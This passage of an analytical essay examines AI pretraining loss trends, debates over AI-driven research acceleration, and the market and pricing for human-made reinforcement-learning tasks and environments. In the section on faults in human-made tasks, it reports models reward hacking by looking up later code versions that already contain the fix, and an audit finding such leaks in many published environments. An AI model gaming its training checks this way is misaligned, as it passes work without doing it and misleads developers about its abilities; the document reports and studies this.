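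OpenAI's log-perplexity figures confirm the stall and also show it ending. Log-perplexity is the loss averaged over tokens, where the loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the value was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. This means that GPT-4o typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent, compared with 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 percent for the unreleased model.

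Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for this speed-up as four to ten times.

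The decline in Anthropic's loss sped up less. The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of 0.020 a year. If we count the unreleased November model, which has a loss of 0.225, the loss has fallen about twice as fast since April. With released models alone, the speed-up is smaller.

A shortage of data should have made the loss fall more slowly, so these figures are evidence against the idea that a shortage had already halted progress in pretraining. They can't show how developers kept lowering the loss, because more human text, rewritten text, larger models and better algorithms would all have that effect. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least separate the effect of compute from the other factors.

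The drop may also partly reflect a larger share of code in training, because OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code. For the same reason, the drop is weak evidence of how well the models predict legal or literary writing. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

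Capability gains have not sped up nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score on Anthropic's index rose by 10 points. At that ratio, the drop of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have come with a gain of about 50 points. The actual gain was about 27, from 149 to 176.4, and reinforcement learning must have contributed some of that. Perhaps the same drop in loss now brings a smaller gain in capability, or perhaps the models improved faster at predicting OpenAI's code than at everything else.

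### The dispute over when and why progress sped up

METR has also studied internal Anthropic data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, the kind of breakdown needed to work out how much each contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

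The conclusions are public, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's contribution to research probably caused more than half of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Data was presumably among the bottlenecks considered, but the analysis of individual bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

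dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. If METR is right about the cause, Anthropic's faster progress is mostly a story about better methods. Those methods could include better ways of making synthetic data, though. dprkay also suggests that the companies that build RL environments may be getting more done now that they have stronger models to work with.

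In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. On the public capability index, the pace of frontier progress doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but only because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace also about doubled, in late 2025. Each company has therefore had one doubling, and nostalgebraist questions whether the second needs a new cause, since Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later. This explanation gives much more of the credit to training on graded problems.

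The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7.6 points over its predecessor in February 2025 with no change in loss. Anthropic was therefore getting a lot out of later training well before the end of that year, so the explanation has to be an increase in the scale of RL rather than its first use. METR's statement about compute is consistent with this, because RL can take a growing share of a total that grows at a steady rate. dprkay thinks RL's share is already so high that it may be impossible to double again.

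The shape of the curve is not settled. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits about as well as a doubling. Because the error bars are wide, dprkay also lists noise among the possibilities. Mowshowitz counters that one can still see a single step at Mythos with public models alone, but not after adding the unreleased models, which raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring as a major factor.

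*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes an explanation for OpenAI's sudden drop in loss that doesn't involve AI-driven research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it succeeded in about March 2026, with a model known as Spud, it could apply two years of accumulated ideas at once and use chips that it couldn't use well before. The date matches the bend in METR's chart, and gw thinks any other theory should have to beat this one. If this explanation is correct, the steep slope reflects a one-time gain from that backlog and should flatten again.

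*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) uses OpenAI's research statistics to dispute METR's conclusion about Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many AI tokens in November as in July and produced far more code, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. If AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should also have had a large effect at OpenAI, whose models are nearly equal. The objection has some force, but experiments need chips, and a fixed supply of chips would keep the number of experiments level even if each experiment had become more informative.

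None of these accounts quantifies how much synthetic data contributed. If a company's AI systems write problems, build environments and propose algorithms, the company could attribute the same improvement to automated research or to synthetic data, and the index would be the same either way.

### Results beyond the human record

Unlike benchmark answers, new mathematical results can't have leaked into the training text. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

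These results show that a model can find solutions that people have not already written down. This fits the theory, which does not limit models to known solutions in mathematics. The model still relied on human data, since it had learned from mathematics that people had published. Success in mathematics, where software can check proofs, is also not evidence of similar progress in medicine or law.

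Pretraining and reinforcement learning can each explain part of the results. A loss of 0.76 is almost exactly that of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results came at the same time as the large improvement in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on mathematics had been under way for two years by then. Long searches on individual problems may also have contributed, as they did for AlphaProof.

A developer could measure how much synthetic problems contributed by training two copies of the same pretrained model with equal compute and testing both on the same open questions. One copy would train only on human-written problems, and the other on both human-written and synthetic problems. No company has published such a comparison for a leading model.

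## How much human work AI companies still buy

If machines could supply all the problems and graders that reasoning training needs, AI companies would have little reason to buy more from people, and their spending on human-made tasks would grow much more slowly than their spending on compute. Business records provide a rough check on whether this is happening.

### What companies buy and what they pay

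In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the startups that sell to them, for a newsletter published by Epoch AI. These startups usually sell environments in which a model performs tasks. For example, a startup might copy the Airbnb website, fill it with invented listings, ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and add a program that checks the answer. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, but demand is now growing fast for office tasks, such as filing an expense report or building a table in a spreadsheet.

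*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 companies founded to sell RL environments. Older data companies such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing also sell them, and can quickly find large numbers of experts. Software engineers build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or bankers devise the tasks and write model solutions and grading rubrics.

Developers also want records of real work. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), data companies buy the emails, chats and business files of bankrupt firms. One data company only wants records from firms that had about 100 people at their peak. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed startups just for their private code.

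| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) | 虎嗅网 |
| Record of a complete piece of work (China) | about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | 虎嗅网 |

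Prices for the best tasks seem to have risen during 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis said in July that developers were paying over $10,000 for the best software tasks, which can each take an engineer a whole day to design. The source is 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese report with an AI-assisted translation of the discussion.

### Where the spending figures come from

The totals in circulation vary a great deal in quality:

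| Figure | Origin | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue, $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Financial documents | High |
| Anthropic, over $1 billion on environments in a year | Press report of a plan under discussion | Fair for the plan, low for actual spending |
| Six Chinese developers, $500 million a year to US firms | Two sellers, citing executives at two buyers | Low |
| All large developers, over $10 billion in 2025 | Rough estimates by investors and insiders | Low |
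| All large developers, over $10 billion in 2026 | SemiAnalysis, with no method given | Low |

The news site The Information saw the Mercor documents. The $614 million was 70 percent more than Mercor took in during all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. Of the $614 million, 91 percent came from companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models).

The 2025 total comes from *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature, which warns that no good statistics exist and attributes most of the spending to about five companies. SemiAnalysis's total for 2026 is hard to compare with it because SemiAnalysis describes that total in one place as the developers' data budgets and in another as their budgets for RL environments alone.

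*AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from the policy group ARI, gives an older, lower figure of roughly $1 billion a year in annotation spending for each leading developer, citing a June 2025 *Time* article.

The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces the $500 million Chinese figure to a *Forbes* report of 5 August 2026. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the figure covers all data labelling and gives no separate amount for environments. Known sales account for only part of it. Mercor gets about 2 percent of its revenue from China, or $40 million a year at its June pace, and a smaller rival, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million. The remainder, up to $410 million, would have to come from Surge, Turing and other vendors. A second Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), puts the country's core budget for advanced data at 1 to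 2 billion yuan, or about $150 to $300 million. Both figures could be right if much of the $500 million pays for simpler labelling. Mercor expects more business in China, and Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company will open an Asian office next year.

Estimates of 2024 revenue differ widely for Scale AI, then one of the largest data companies. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang quote Bloomberg's figure of $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel give more than $1.4 billion.

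### Growth next to compute spending

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for research and development alone, roughly double the 2025 figure. The research and development figure is more relevant here, since the rest presumably goes mostly to running models for users.

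Spending on human-made data also doubled if the five or so big buyers spent $1 billion each in mid-2025 and spend $10 billion in total in 2026. If they had already spent $10 billion in 2025, it may hardly have grown. "Over $10 billion" is only a lower bound in both years, so the growth factor could be almost anything from one upwards.

Mercor's growth is much better documented. Its revenue averaged $30 million a month in 2025 and $102 million a month in the first half of 2026, a 3.4-fold increase. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's annualised revenue (the latest pace extended to a full year) at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million a year later and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. By that estimate, it grew 22-fold in 2025 and about fourfold in the next ten months, faster than either measure of OpenAI's compute spending.

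But a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals. Several developers mostly stopped buying from Scale AI after Meta invested in it, because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were asking for, and they had to take that business elsewhere. Palazzolo also notes that developers have sometimes cut their spending on data companies, and that Scale missed its revenue and profit targets one year. Mercor's figures therefore show strong demand for expert work, but they overstate the growth of the whole market by an unknown amount.

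How large the data bill looks depends on the comparison. Anthropic's planned $1 billion is about 5 percent of OpenAI's $19 billion, and a fifth of a $10 billion total, or $2 billion, would be about 10 percent. Zhu and Kang, however, argue that human data probably costs more than the compute for training. Both can be true, because most research compute seems to go to things other than the final run of a released model. At the prices Epoch AI used for DeepSeek-V3, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million, so $1 billion would pay for five.

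### Why money is a poor measure of human input

A million dollars buys 5,000 tasks at $200 or 100 tasks at $10,000. If a company shifts toward the expensive tasks, its spending can rise much faster than the number of tasks it buys. If an expensive task takes an engineer a day and a cheap one takes an hour, the total hours of work can also rise while the number of tasks falls.

Some buyers pay more for the same work. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a buyer who wants exclusive use of a task or environment pays four to five times as much. Reuse lowers the cost per task. A $20,000 copy of a website can support hundreds of tasks, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies and reuses them for later models. If a copy is used for 200 tasks and three models, it costs about $33 per task for each model.

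The compute that one task can absorb also varies enormously. Mechanize, a company that builds software tasks, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during RL. A task that costs $200 is then 8 percent of the combined bill, one that costs $2,000 is 45 percent, and one that costs $10,000 is 81 percent. (Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it benefits if buyers think of cheap ones as a waste of compute.)

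At the DeepSeek-V3 price, $2,400 pays for about 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 80,000 tasks. The earlier estimate of ten million assumed a mid-sized model and about a hundredth of that compute per problem. The 80,000 figure is probably too low, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text. Still, long tasks for large models use so much compute that a run could need closer to a hundred thousand tasks than ten million.

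Spending figures also leave out a lot of human work. OpenAI is building its own team for human data, and xAI has hired tutors from the start. An insider told 虎嗅网 that 90 percent of DeepSeek's researchers do data-related work. According to *The data industry is still immature*, one reason is that Chinese developers find that vendors' data is often poor, so their researchers spend much of their time making environments by hand. Companies like Cursor can also turn records of customers writing code in their software into training tasks without buying anything.

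In other cases, the money buys less human work than it seems to. 虎嗅网 describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through one subcontractor after another until the pay per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5 percent of the delivery was careful work and the rest was padding, some of it synthetic. Buyers now test whether each supplier's data improves a model and permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't. Barber and Denain heard similar worries about contractors secretly using language models to do the work.

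### Machines that build environments

Automation has gone furthest in software. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that starts from 450,000 pull requests (changes that programmers proposed to public projects) and keeps those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model reads each project's files and writes installation instructions, and the pipeline then runs the tests. At least one test must fail before the fix, and every test that failed must pass after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 pull requests.

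DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. People wrote the original projects, fixes and tests, but DeepSeek didn't have to pay anyone to write them again. Kourabi and Patel think leading developers probably combine tasks like these with artificial bugs, as in SWE-smith.

Outside software, AI had taken over much less of the work by early 2026. Kourabi and Patel found that people still wrote most rubrics. A few startups were trying to automate this, but developers preferred rubrics written by people. One researcher told Barber and Denain that everyone uses AI to quickly build copies of websites, but that many are too buggy to be useful. Academic generators such as CUA-Gym have since produced large numbers of working environments, though it's unclear how much companies rely on similar tools.

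According to 虎嗅网, Chinese developers who buy 100,000 human-made items may also use machines to rework them into 300,000, and the supplier then can't sell them more of the same kind. For example, a vendor that has delivered data on one branch of law has to move on to another.

### Faults in human-made tasks

Human work is not always a sound standard to train against. OpenAI prepared the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified with unusual care. In 2024, it had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. It later audited 138 of those that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some had tests so narrow that they rejected correct fixes. OpenAI picked these problems because o3 had trouble with them, so the rate for the whole set is surely lower, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16 percent of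 the 500. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for the same kinds of flaw.

Physics has the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of answers that graders had marked wrong on six benchmarks. The benchmark was at fault in 63 percent of the audited cases, and in many of these the model was right and the reference solution was wrong. Chandra and colleagues also saw this in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), a set of 50 unpublished calculations that would take a leading physicist about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until the model's work exposed errors in the human solutions.

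ZAYA1's developers observed that such faults do more damage late in training. If 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a model that gets half of the questions right will mostly be marked wrong for its own mistakes. Once a model gets 98 percent right, about seven in ten of the answers marked wrong will actually be correct.

Training environments can also give away the solution. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model had such leaks in the logs of Git, the system that records changes to code. They don't explain how they counted, and they are raising support for a project to audit such environments. Preventing such leaks takes many rounds of revision,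 which is part of what buyers pay for.

### A limit or a seed

One can read these records as evidence that human input still limits training. The companies with the best problem-writing models pay people thousands of dollars for a single task, which would make little sense if their models could write equally good ones. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named quality control at scale as the main bottleneck. Hard tasks also need people to check them, because a task that a model never solves may be impossible. One founder wanted a second person to solve such tasks without seeing the answer. Mercor estimates that developers have only 2 to 5 percent of the data they need, but it sells data and so has a commercial interest in a low estimate.

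The other reading is that people supply a small amount of data and machines produce the rest. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). That is about $410 million for the first half of 2026. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would pay for some 4,000 people working full time, which is very little labor compared with the compute used to train on their tasks. Small sets of tasks can also have large effects. Mercor reports that training a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,928 tasks written by specialists raised its score on a separate set of 480 from 16.1 to 27.3 percent. At ordinary prices those tasks would cost $4 million at most.

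The seed of human-provided data would have to stay roughly the same size while compute grew, and so far it hasn't. Mercor's monthly payments to contractors appear to have more than tripled between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Unless average hourly pay also tripled, its contractors worked many more hours, though some of them may previously have done the same work for Scale.

The kind of work that AI companies pay people for has changed, though. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, while demand for office work was growing quickly. In Forethought's terms, machines now supply much of the quantity in fields that developers already cover, and developers pay people mainly for coverage of new ones. How much human work developers need would then depend on how many kinds of work remain to be covered and how much skill carries over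 between them. Mercor expects foundation-model companies' share of its revenue to fall from 91 percent to less than a third by 2030, but this doesn't mean that AI developers will buy less, because Mercor expects sales to other businesses to make up the difference.
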